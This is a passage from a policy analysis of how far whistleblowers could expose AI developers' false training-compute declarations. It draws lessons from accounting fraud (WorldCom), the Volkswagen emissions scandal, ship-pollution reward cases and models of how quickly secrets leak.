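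For example, if frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one in three.

That is close to what they found. Their estimates range from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of fraud. From their preferred figure of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), they estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

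If the new auditors and everyone else still missed some of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the real detection rate is even lower. The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them.

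Together, the two studies suggest that employees are the first to expose roughly 4% of all frauds (12% of the third that come to light). Even if insiders prompted all 64 of the cases that companies revealed themselves, the figure would be only about 14%.

These percentages do not apply directly to AI developers, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator can watch each of them more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of listed companies. But a regulator that expects whistleblowers to catch most false compute figures expects more from them than whistleblowers, auditors, journalists and short sellers combined achieve in accounting.

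### Effects on penalties and later behaviour

Tips also seem to help regulators after a fraud has come to light. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched employees' complaints to the US government with enforcement actions over false accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

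An insider who can tell investigators which documents to request would plausibly save them time and strengthen their case. But employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have attracted heavy penalties anyway. The study controlled for differences between cases, but it could not assign whistleblowers to them at random.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, found that companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation became less likely than comparable companies to misreport their accounts, and less aggressive in avoiding tax. If AI developers respond in the same way, a tip about one model could lead them to report compute more accurately for later models, even if the regulator never imposes a fine. However, some of the companies in the study may have learned to hide their misreporting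 better.

### Whether rewards produce more tips

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. This reward matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries.

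The 41% is only seven of 17 cases, and one executive, Donald McLendon, was the source in both the Columbia/HCA and Olsten cases. A reward also did not motivate everyone. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no reward suit and went to prison for his own part in the fraud. The researchers did check whether heavier regulation or flatter hierarchies in health care could explain the difference, and neither did.

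*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides further support from a much larger set of False Claims Act cases. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and a higher share of them ended in settlements. This should somewhat reassure regulators who worry that rewards would bring them too many worthless claims. The health-care figures are also reassuring, since suits that the researchers classed as frivolous made up 37% of shareholder suits in health care and 58% in other industries.

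The successful reward suits in the sample of Dyck and colleagues paid whistleblowers an average of $46.7 million, in some cases after five or ten years. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The SEC has run its own reward programme since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also gave whistleblowers some legal protection. A whistleblower qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC then pays a total award of between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators considerable time but received no payment because the SEC had collected no money.

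Within the 10–30% range, the SEC pays more for important information and for continuing help, such as explaining complicated transactions or identifying documents and witnesses. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. It normally pays the full 30% if it expects the award to be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing to reduce it.

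SEC whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, compared with over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Awards for the full year still more than doubled, according to a law-firm summary by Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

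Future whistleblower awards may be smaller because they are paid from sanctions, and the SEC is imposing fewer of them. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), puts total sanctions for fiscal 2026 at about $1.1 billion from 348 enforcement actions, continuing a decline.

The SEC also has to sort through many tips. It received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, although two people sent about 12,000 of them. Whistleblowers classified only 11% of the tips as concerning company disclosures and finances. An office that checked compute figures at a handful of developers would receive far fewer tips, but it would still need staff who could recognise the good ones.

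Whistleblowers are rarely motivated by money alone. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, financial incentives played a part in 27% of the cases, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons for reporting. But few of them could have claimed a reward, so the cases are weak evidence about people who would report only for money.

### How WorldCom's auditors found $3.8 billion

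The accounting fraud most like a false compute figure is probably the one at WorldCom, an American telecoms company. In June 2002, WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment. Its internal auditors had uncovered the scheme in about a month.

The money was mostly "line costs", the fees that WorldCom paid other telephone companies to use their networks. A company must count such fees as an expense when it uses the service, but it can spread the cost of equipment over the equipment's useful life. A $100 million network fee therefore reduces this year's profit by $100 million. If the company pretends the fee bought an asset that will last ten years, this year's profit falls by only $10 million.

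WorldCom's finance staff began moving line costs into asset accounts in 2001. According to the SEC's complaint of June 2002, the company reported line costs of $14.7 billion for 2001 when the true figure was $17.8 billion. The understatement turned a pre-tax loss of $662 million into a profit of $2.4 billion.

In October 2002, Susan Pulliam and Deborah Solomon described in the *Wall Street Journal* how WorldCom's internal auditors discovered the company's accounting fraud. Cynthia Cooper ran the internal audit department, which mainly looked for inefficiency and left the financial accounts to Arthur Andersen. In May 2002, a colleague sent one of her managers a newspaper article about a former employee in Texas who had lost his job after questioning WorldCom's capital spending. Cooper's team then began to investigate that spending.

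Gene Morse, one of the auditors, got access to the full accounting ledger with help from a colleague in IT. In late May, he found $500 million of supposed computer spending with no supporting paperwork. By early June, the team had identified about $2 billion in questionable entries. Morse often worked at night and copied the data onto a disc in case somebody tried to destroy it.

Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. She went instead to the head of the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. Her team also questioned the accountants who had made the entries, none of whom could produce supporting documents. WorldCom's controller admitted that no accounting standard justified the transfers. The board dismissed Sullivan, and the company announced on 25 June that its figures had been false.

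Cooper's team could see where each sum was first recorded and where the finance staff had moved it, and that no purchase matched it. They could also compare the ledger with WorldCom's published accounts. They did not have to prove a motive, because the rule on line costs was clear enough to establish that the accounts were wrong without one. Sullivan argued that WorldCom could delay recording the cost of network capacity as an expense until the capacity brought in revenue, but the outside auditors rejected this.

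Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, audited WorldCom throughout the fraud. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who investigated for WorldCom's board, found that the company had repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to its computerised ledger. An employee who had help from a colleague in IT therefore saw more of the ledger than Andersen did.

Dyck and colleagues include WorldCom in their sample of 216 fraud cases but not in their list of frauds exposed by employees, presumably because the company announced the fraud itself. If so, the 17% of cases they credit to employees leaves out one of the most famous insider discoveries of accounting fraud.

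### What carries over to training compute

A developer could understate its training compute with WorldCom's method, by recording part of a training run as an experiment, much as WorldCom recorded network fees as equipment. An operator might notice that somebody had relabeled a group of jobs after the run ended, and an engineer might know that those jobs produced no experimental results but did update the final model. As at WorldCom, the evidence would be records that didn't match the label.

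The operator would find it harder to make this comparison. Cooper's team could read WorldCom's published accounts, but most engineers and operators never see the compute figure their company declares. A developer could come closer to the conditions Cooper's team had by giving an internal auditor access to the job logs and the calculation behind the declared figure, and by letting the auditor report directly to the board.

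Confidentiality also prevents most of the outsiders who expose accounting fraud from checking reported compute. Analysts, short sellers and the media exposed 41% of the 152 cases in the table, and they can start from published accounts. If a developer reports its compute only to the European Commission, these groups have no figure to question. Insiders would probably expose a larger share of the false figures that were discovered, but fewer might be discovered overall.

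Accounting also shows that outside auditors can get better at detecting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed 6% of frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 24% afterwards, although the later figure represents only nine cases. The Act made auditors answer to independent directors and required them to evaluate companies' internal controls, and Enron had just shown them the consequences of missing a fraud. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require an independent auditor to certify a compute figure. If lawmakers add such a requirement, WorldCom's treatment of Andersen is a good reason to guarantee auditors access to the original logs.

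Definitions are a bigger obstacle. WorldCom's true line costs for 2001 were about 21% higher than it reported, and the understatement was enough to hide a loss. A gap of that size in a compute figure would fall within the European Commission's 30% margin, and the developer could also dispute which work counts. Insiders could make a case as clear as Cooper's only if the rules clearly defined which work to count, or if the developer's messages showed that it knew it had mislabeled the work.

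Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 pays whistleblowers a share of the fines. The SEC's programme might sometimes reward them instead, because securities fraud can include hiding a separate offence from investors. Dyck and colleagues give the example of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued it for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on illegal price-fixing. In their sample, 35% of the cases involved this kind of omission. An employee who reported an undeclared training run could therefore qualify for an SEC award if the developer had misled investors by hiding it and the resulting sanctions exceeded $1 million. The SEC would pay nothing for a report of a false figure that mattered only to an AI regulator.

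## Insider tips in the detection of emissions fraud

Outsiders can usually trace the money in an accounting fraud only through records. Emissions are physical, so outsiders with the right instruments can sometimes measure them without the company's help. This works well for a car's exhaust but badly for oil that a ship dumped in mid-ocean last month. Insiders have played very different roles in these two kinds of case.

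### What Volkswagen's engineers knew

Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States between 2009 and 2015 with software that recognised official emissions tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, within the legal limit. On the road it cut back the emission controls, and some cars emitted up to 35 times the limit. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law.

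The best account of who knew is the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, whose concept came from Audi, existed only to beat the emissions test and could not be used in the American engine. That autumn, engineers objected to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

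In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Some employees objected again and asked their superiors for a decision, and in April 2013 a senior manager approved the change.

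Employees raised the problem internally at least three times in seven years, and each time the managers who heard them chose to continue. CarAdvice's *Volkswagen engine developers, board member knew of emissions testing defeat device* cites a German press report in which an employee says he also told a senior manager outside the department. The statement of facts mentions no disclosure to a regulator before August 2015, more than nine years after the first warning.

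Dozens of people seem to have known about Volkswagen's emissions fraud, though there is no exact count. Fortune's *Dozens of managers implicated in Volkswagen scandal* (2015) cites a *Der Spiegel* report that at least 30 people were involved. German prosecutors had identified 39 suspected engineers by 2018, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Preparing for Mass Firings* (2018). About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted documents as the scandal was about to break, and IndustryWeek reports that around 50 employees came forward after Volkswagen promised not to punish them. These groups probably overlap, and some of the 50 may have known very little. Staff at a Berlin engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen also helped create the software used in the fraud.

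This weakens the assumption that a training run with hundreds of contributors could not stay secret. Volkswagen's engineers also had clearer signs of wrongdoing than most AI engineers would have, because the emissions limit was public and the software had no legitimate purpose.

### How road tests exposed the gap

The Volkswagen investigation began without a tip. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the tests.

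The university's team drove three cars around California in 2013 with portable instruments on board. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route. In the laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre, half the limit, so it emitted 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

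The laboratory result was important because high emissions on the road could have had other causes, such as a fault or hard driving. The team obtained it partly by luck, having planned to test around its own campus and in northern Florida but ended up in southern California in its search for suitable cars. There it could use the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). A West Virginia University presentation (2019) credits "serendipity" with a major role. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

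CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed driving patterns and technical faults. It also offered a software update, which it presented as an improvement, but the update included the steering-wheel check and made the cheating more precise. CARB ran its own tests, and its spokesman told ABC News that "every time we kept on finding the same result" (Kim and Kerley, 2015, in *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*). The regulators asked more specific questions and eventually threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models for sale.

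### The disclosure in August 2015

On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen managers approved a script that would keep the software hidden from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) at a meeting the next day. At the meeting, an employee ignored the instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road.

*Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy* (FBI agent Dinsmore, 2016) describes an employee in the engine development department. Two days before a meeting, Schmidt wrote that another manager had said this employee should stay away "so he would not have to consciously lie". The employee later agreed to cooperate in exchange for a promise that the US government would not prosecute him.

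He may not have been the first to speak. *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that Stuart Johnson, who headed Volkswagen's American office for dealing with regulators, had told a CARB official about the software several days earlier, also against orders. The article treats Johnson and the cooperating witness as the same person, but Dinsmore's description suggests they were two people. Either way, the disclosure came about 17 months after Volkswagen learned of the road tests, by which time regulators already knew something was wrong.

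The employee at the meeting was something between a witness and a whistleblower, because CARB had chosen the subject but he decided to tell the truth about it. Repeated tests had shown that the cars emitted too much on the road, but he revealed that Volkswagen had designed them to do so, which the tests had not established. A manager formally admitted it on 3 September, and the company later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

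The disclosure also covered only cars with 2.0-litre engines, though Audi had designed a different defeat device for 3.0-litre engines. CARB had asked about the larger engines in January 2015, received a false assurance in March and approved the cars the next day. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the agency added screening for defeat devices to its checks after the scandal broke. In November, the EPA accused Volkswagen over the larger engines too. Volkswagen denied the accusation the same day, but 17 days later Audi admitted that one of its undisclosed functions was a defeat device. A regulator that receives a confession about one training run should probably ask about the developer's other runs.

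An AI regulator could copy some of what worked for CARB. The Volkswagen managers' script failed because someone who knew the truth was in the room, and Volkswagen had considered keeping him out. If the AI Office doubts a declared figure, it would do better to ask for the engineers who ran the training job than to accept whoever the company sends. It would have less leverage than CARB, however, because Volkswagen needed a certificate before it could sell a car, whereas an AI provider notifies the Commission of a model but does not need its approval to release it.

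The larger difficulty is that CARB's staff had road test results to ask about. Without those results, they would have had no particular reason to question Volkswagen's account.

### Ships' crews and the half-fine award

Water mixed with oil collects in a ship's engine room. The international MARPOL rules require the crew to clean it before pumping it overboard and to log the discharge in an oil record book. Cleaning takes time and money, so some engineers bypass the cleaning equipment and falsify the book. By the time the ship reaches port, the oil has usually dispersed, and an inspector may find nothing wrong with the paperwork.

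The United States can prosecute when a ship brings a false record book into an American port, even if the dumping happened far out at sea. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a knowing violation is a felony, and the court may award up to half of the fine to a person whose information led to the conviction.

Crew members provide the information in many ship pollution cases. National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?* credits whistleblowers with 76% of the successful cases between 1993 and 2017, based on court records from 100 prosecutions. The centre campaigns for whistleblowers, but the Department of Justice also attributed over half of its prosecutions involving oily water separators, which remove oil from ships' wastewater, to whistleblower reports, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). By contrast, employees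 exposed only 17% of the accounting frauds whose discovery Dyck and colleagues traced to employees or outsiders.

The shipping figures are shares of the cases that reached court, and nobody knows how much dumping goes unreported. If prosecutors can rarely win without a crew member's evidence, whistleblowers will account for most convictions even if very few crews report anything.

In 2007, the shipping company Overseas Shipholding Group received a $37 million penalty, at the time the largest for deliberate pollution from ships. According to the Center for Public Integrity, twelve crew members received $437,500 each, a total of $5.25 million, or about 14% of the penalty. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court award whistleblowers up to half of the fine imposed under that Act, which may be only part of what a company pays.

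The crew had gone to some trouble to collect and deliver evidence. One man kept a secret journal hidden inside another book. An engineer accused the company of wrongdoing and, on his way back to the Philippines, reached the Coast Guard with help from a hotel's night clerk. Another engineer wrote from an internet café.

In a later case, a crew member named Salvador Lopez had hundreds of photographs of the dumping on his phone. Two companies agreed to pay $1.2 million each, and he stood to receive up to $925,000, according to a *New York Times* story summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012). Other awards are smaller. *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists a 2020 discharge case in which three men shared $450,000 from a $2 million fine.

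It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the money. In a brief quoted by the Environmental Law Institute (2019), the Department of Justice argued that an award compensates crew members for the risk they take and may encourage crews on other ships to report. But ships also differ from offices in ways that help whistleblowers. Coast Guard inspectors come aboard, so a crew member can approach one in person, and a photograph of a pipe is easy to take and understand. A training engineer who wanted comparable evidence might have to copy job logs from a system that records who opened them.

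Awards can also delay reports. Maritime Professional describes a few cases in which whistleblowers gathered information for months, and raises the concern that crews wait for an American port instead of telling the company's safety contact ashore. An engineer who expected half of a fine might wait until a developer had filed a false figure, even though a warning during the training run could have prevented the false filing. Cutting awards for late reports, as the SEC does, would reduce that temptation, provided the rules count the delay from when the insider first knew of the problem.

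### False carbon data

False carbon data is the closest of these frauds to a false compute figure, because companies often calculate their greenhouse-gas emissions instead of measuring them. A coal power plant can calculate its emissions by multiplying the amount of coal it burns by the coal's carbon content, much as a developer calculates compute by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. If the reported carbon content is too low, the emissions total will be too low even if the plant counts every tonne of coal.

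China's national carbon market began trading in 2021. Reports that July showed that a technical service company had falsified emissions data for its clients, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. The environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams between October and December. In March 2022 it named four firms that had falsified clients' data, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. Reuters reported that the methods included forged test reports and fake coal samples.

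Inspectors deserve most of the credit for exposing the four firms, although the earlier reports had already alerted the ministry to the problem. Dialogue Earth describes all four as auditing companies, so their clients' figures came with a worthless outside check. A law requiring developers to hire an auditor for their compute figures could fail in the same way unless inspectors sometimes checked the original logs, as the Chinese teams did with coal samples.

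Insiders played a larger role in a case about carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. C-Quest Capital earned credits by supplying efficient cookstoves, mainly to households in Africa. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged its former chief executive and its former head of carbon accounting with manipulating data to obtain millions of credits and using false data to secure more than $100 million in investment (Bloomberg, *Carbon Offset Pioneer Charged With $100 Million Fraud Scheme*, 2024; OPIS, *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*). According to the law firm whistleblower.law, the former chief operating officer pleaded guilty and cooperated with the investigation.

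His cooperation came with a guilty plea, so it is not evidence that an insider started the case. But as at Volkswagen, the government built its case with help from participants in the fraud.

### How training compute compares

The table compares the cases on four points that could affect whether insiders speak up and whether their tips are needed. Several entries, including the whole bottom row, are judgements.

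| | Volkswagen | Ships | Carbon data | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Yes, on the road | Rarely, once the oil disperses | Partly, by retesting coal or visiting households | Only roughly, and only for released models |
| How many insiders know? | Dozens | Part of one crew | Some executives, plant staff or auditors | Possibly hundreds know about the run, but few know the declared figure |
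| Is there a reward? | No dedicated award | Up to half the fine | Sometimes, if US investors or markets are affected | None under the AI laws, possibly one from the SEC |
| Can the informant leave easily? | Often not | Between contracts, but not mid-voyage | Varies | Usually |

Outside measurement and rewards for insiders can both help expose false reports, but training compute has little of either. Ships also lack outside measurement, but their crews can earn a reward for reporting violations, which helps make up for it. Volkswagen's employees had no such reward, and it took years for outside measurement to expose the fraud.

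Outsiders can't check a developer's past training runs the way they could rent a Volkswagen and test it on the road. The nearest equivalent is to estimate compute from a model's test scores, as Erben and colleagues suggest. This might catch a gap as large as the Jetta's, which was at least fifteenfold, but it would miss a compute figure that was 30% too low.

A ship's engineer can compare the record book with what happened in the engine room, and Volkswagen's engineers could compare what the software did with a public limit. AI engineers who never see the declared compute figure can't make such a comparison, so the hundreds of contributors to a large model may include fewer useful witnesses than the engine-room crew of a single tanker.

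If European law offered informants half of the fine, as the American shipping law does, an informant could receive up to €7.5 million from a €15 million fine, and a large developer could be fined more. The size of the award matters relative to the informant's pay. An award of $437,500 is many years' pay for most seafarers, but a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn more than that in a year.

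AI engineers can also change jobs more easily than most insiders in emissions cases. Volkswagen dominates its home town of Wolfsburg, so a diesel specialist there would have had few other employers to turn to. A seafarer can leave when a contract ends but may depend on the same recruiters for the next one. AI developers compete for experienced staff, so an engineer who reports a false figure has a better chance of finding another job, although leaving may mean giving up shares. This mobility also makes it easier for an engineer who dislikes the deception to join a rival without reporting it.

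People who took part in the fraud can still be prosecuted after they leave the company. They often have the best evidence, as the Volkswagen and C-Quest cases suggest. A regulator may therefore have to offer leniency as well as money to hear from the staff who prepared a false compute figure.

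## How likely it is that someone speaks, and what silence shows

Dozens of people knew about Volkswagen's software, but for nine years none of them seems to have told a regulator. Ships' crews have repeatedly exposed their employers for dumping, although far fewer people on a ship know about it. Having more witnesses makes a report more likely, but how much more depends on how willing each one is to speak and whether they decide independently.

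### The simplest estimate

Suppose that n people know a compute figure is false, and that each has a probability p of reporting it to a regulator in a given year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is what remains:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who could recognise a false declaration independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report in that year is 33% with 20 such people and 98% with 200. If each person's chance is only 0.2%, those figures fall to 4% and 33%. A tenfold mistake about people's willingness to report matters as much as a tenfold mistake about their number, and nobody has measured willingness at AI developers. The number is also uncertain, but since few employees see the declared figure,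 it may be closer to 20 than to 200 even at a developer where hundreds worked on the model.

Volkswagen gives a rough test of the formula. If 30 people knew for nine years and each had a 2% chance of speaking per year, the chance of at least one report was 99.6%. If each had a 0.2% chance per year, it was 42%. Some of the 30 probably learned of the software late, but even if they all knew for half as long, the chance at the higher rate would be 93%. Either each person's chance of speaking was well below 2% per year, or something kept the whole group quiet.

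### When a whole group stays silent

The formula treats each insider's decision to speak as independent, but insiders share managers, legal advice and a sense of what is normal. If the company's lawyers have told everyone that a stage of training doesn't have to be counted, 200 engineers may stay silent for the same reason.

Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the group would ever speak. The chance of a report then cannot exceed one half, however many people know. If p is 2% in the groups that might speak, 200 people give a 49% chance of a report, instead of the 98% they would give if every group might speak. Raising p to 4% in those groups, so that the average across all groups is 2%, increases the chance only to 50%.

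Waiting is also less useful if employees may all stay silent together. If 200 people decide separately and each has a 2% chance of reporting in a given year, a regulator who hears nothing in the first year still has a 98% chance of receiving a report in the second. Now suppose there was an even chance from the start that nobody in the group would ever report, and that otherwise they decide separately as before. After a silent first year, it is almost certain that nobody will, and the chance of a report in the second year is under 2%. Something, such as the law or the reward, would have to change before a report became likely.

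Some evidence suggests that willingness to speak varies between organisations. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker found that in at least 67% of their cases the organisation had already been the subject of whistleblowing, and in at least 53% it was again later. But most of these organisations were very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so they had more people who could speak and more wrongdoing to speak about.

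Colleagues can also encourage one another to speak up, as the groups who came forward at Volkswagen and Overseas Shipholding Group suggest. A regulator should therefore expect long silences followed by several tips close together.

### Leak rates in large conspiracies

The best-known attempt to put a number on p comes from a physicist's work on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could stay secret. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

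| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to p. His formula for the chance L that a secret has leaked after t years is:

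L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know. When the chances are small, this gives almost the same answer as the simpler formula. It gives odd results for huge groups, because the chance of a leak in the first year can't exceed 63% even if a million people know.

Using the lowest of his three rates, Grimes calculated that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked on NASA's programmes in 1965 would have a 95% chance of leaking within four years. About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of a leak.

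A false compute figure would involve far fewer people. For a group of 200, Grimes's formula gives a 0.08% chance of exposure within a year at his lowest rate and a 4.7% chance at his highest. Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* shows that the same formula rules out few secrets kept by small groups. A group of 100 would need about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of a leak at the lowest rate, and about 124 years at the FBI rate. If Grimes's rates applied to AI developers, a false compute figure would probably stay secret for longer than the company existed, although his work is often cited as proof that secrets don't last.

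The rates are too uncertain for that conclusion. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secret. Grimes counted every NSA employee as a potential leaker of PRISM. He deliberately chose high numbers because they lower p, which favours the conspiracy theories he was testing, but a regulator who wants a realistic p can't use them. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, p rises from 0.02% to 0.44% a year, which is within the range of the simple examples above.

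Hagen's other main objection works in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and including those that never did would lower p, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his high headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen also disputes the 25 years for Tuskegee. The study began in 1932 and lasted 40 years, but Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors had an effective treatment and withheld it. Using 40 years would reduce the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million.

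The mathematics was also flawed. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that for shrinking groups, Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already leaked falling over time, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction* and kept his conclusions, which assumed groups of constant size. Another reader complained that three estimates, one of them more than 50 times the others, were too few to support any general value of p. That criticism seems right, and the correction does not address it.

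Grimes also assumes that people act independently. His follow-up on the pandemic, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes leaks as independent events in a "memoryless" process, so a secret is no less likely to leak after ten years of silence than it was at the start. The Volkswagen case suggests, however, that people who stay silent for a long time can get into the habit of it.

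One leak is not always enough to expose a secret, and Hagen shows that it was not enough even for the NSA's PRISM program. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress looked into it, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Edward Snowden came forward with documents in 2013. An engineer who says from memory that a declared compute figure is too low could easily see as little change as Klein did.

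### Thirty people who did speak

Beri and Baker studied 30 individual whistleblowers, drawn at random from two public lists of notable cases, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. For each, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where they couldn't establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, if 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and three more might have, the retaliation rate is 57–67%.

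Harassment was the most common form of retaliation against the whistleblowers (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of them, though it helped the careers of 17–30%. Nearly all were insiders, and at least 77% made their first report while they still worked for the organisation.

Only four whistleblowers, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it, so a regulator will often be a whistleblower's second or third choice. The engineers at Volkswagen also reported internally first, but they went no further.

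The sample has a serious selection bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose reports came to nothing, so it can't be used to estimate p. The 13% figure for anonymity is surely too low for whistleblowers in general, because a person who is never named rarely becomes notable. The retaliation figure may be too high, since a dismissal makes a better news story than a manager who listens and fixes the problem. Still, Dyck and colleagues found an even higher rate of retaliation among the named employees who exposed accounting frauds.

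### Reports that arrive after the run has finished

At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but the wrongdoing usually lasted much longer than that. In the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end, the median duration was three years. The mean was about seven years, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

A large training run, by contrast, typically takes two to six months. The table applies the simple formula to different periods. It assumes that people decide independently and are equally likely to speak in any month.

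| People who know | Chance that each reports per year | Within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 200 | 2% | 64% | 98% | Almost 100% |

The three-month column is probably too optimistic. People need time to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do, and many will ask a manager first. Stopping an undeclared run before it finishes requires either a large group of insiders willing to speak or another way to find the run.

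A late report is still useful against a false figure, because the figure stays false after the chips are being used for other work. The developer may also repeat the false figure in later documents, which gives more people a chance to see it. The main risk of delay is losing evidence, because staff leave and companies delete old logs. An employee who has left still remembers the run, but usually can't open the records that would prove the figure false.

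### What AI staff stand to lose

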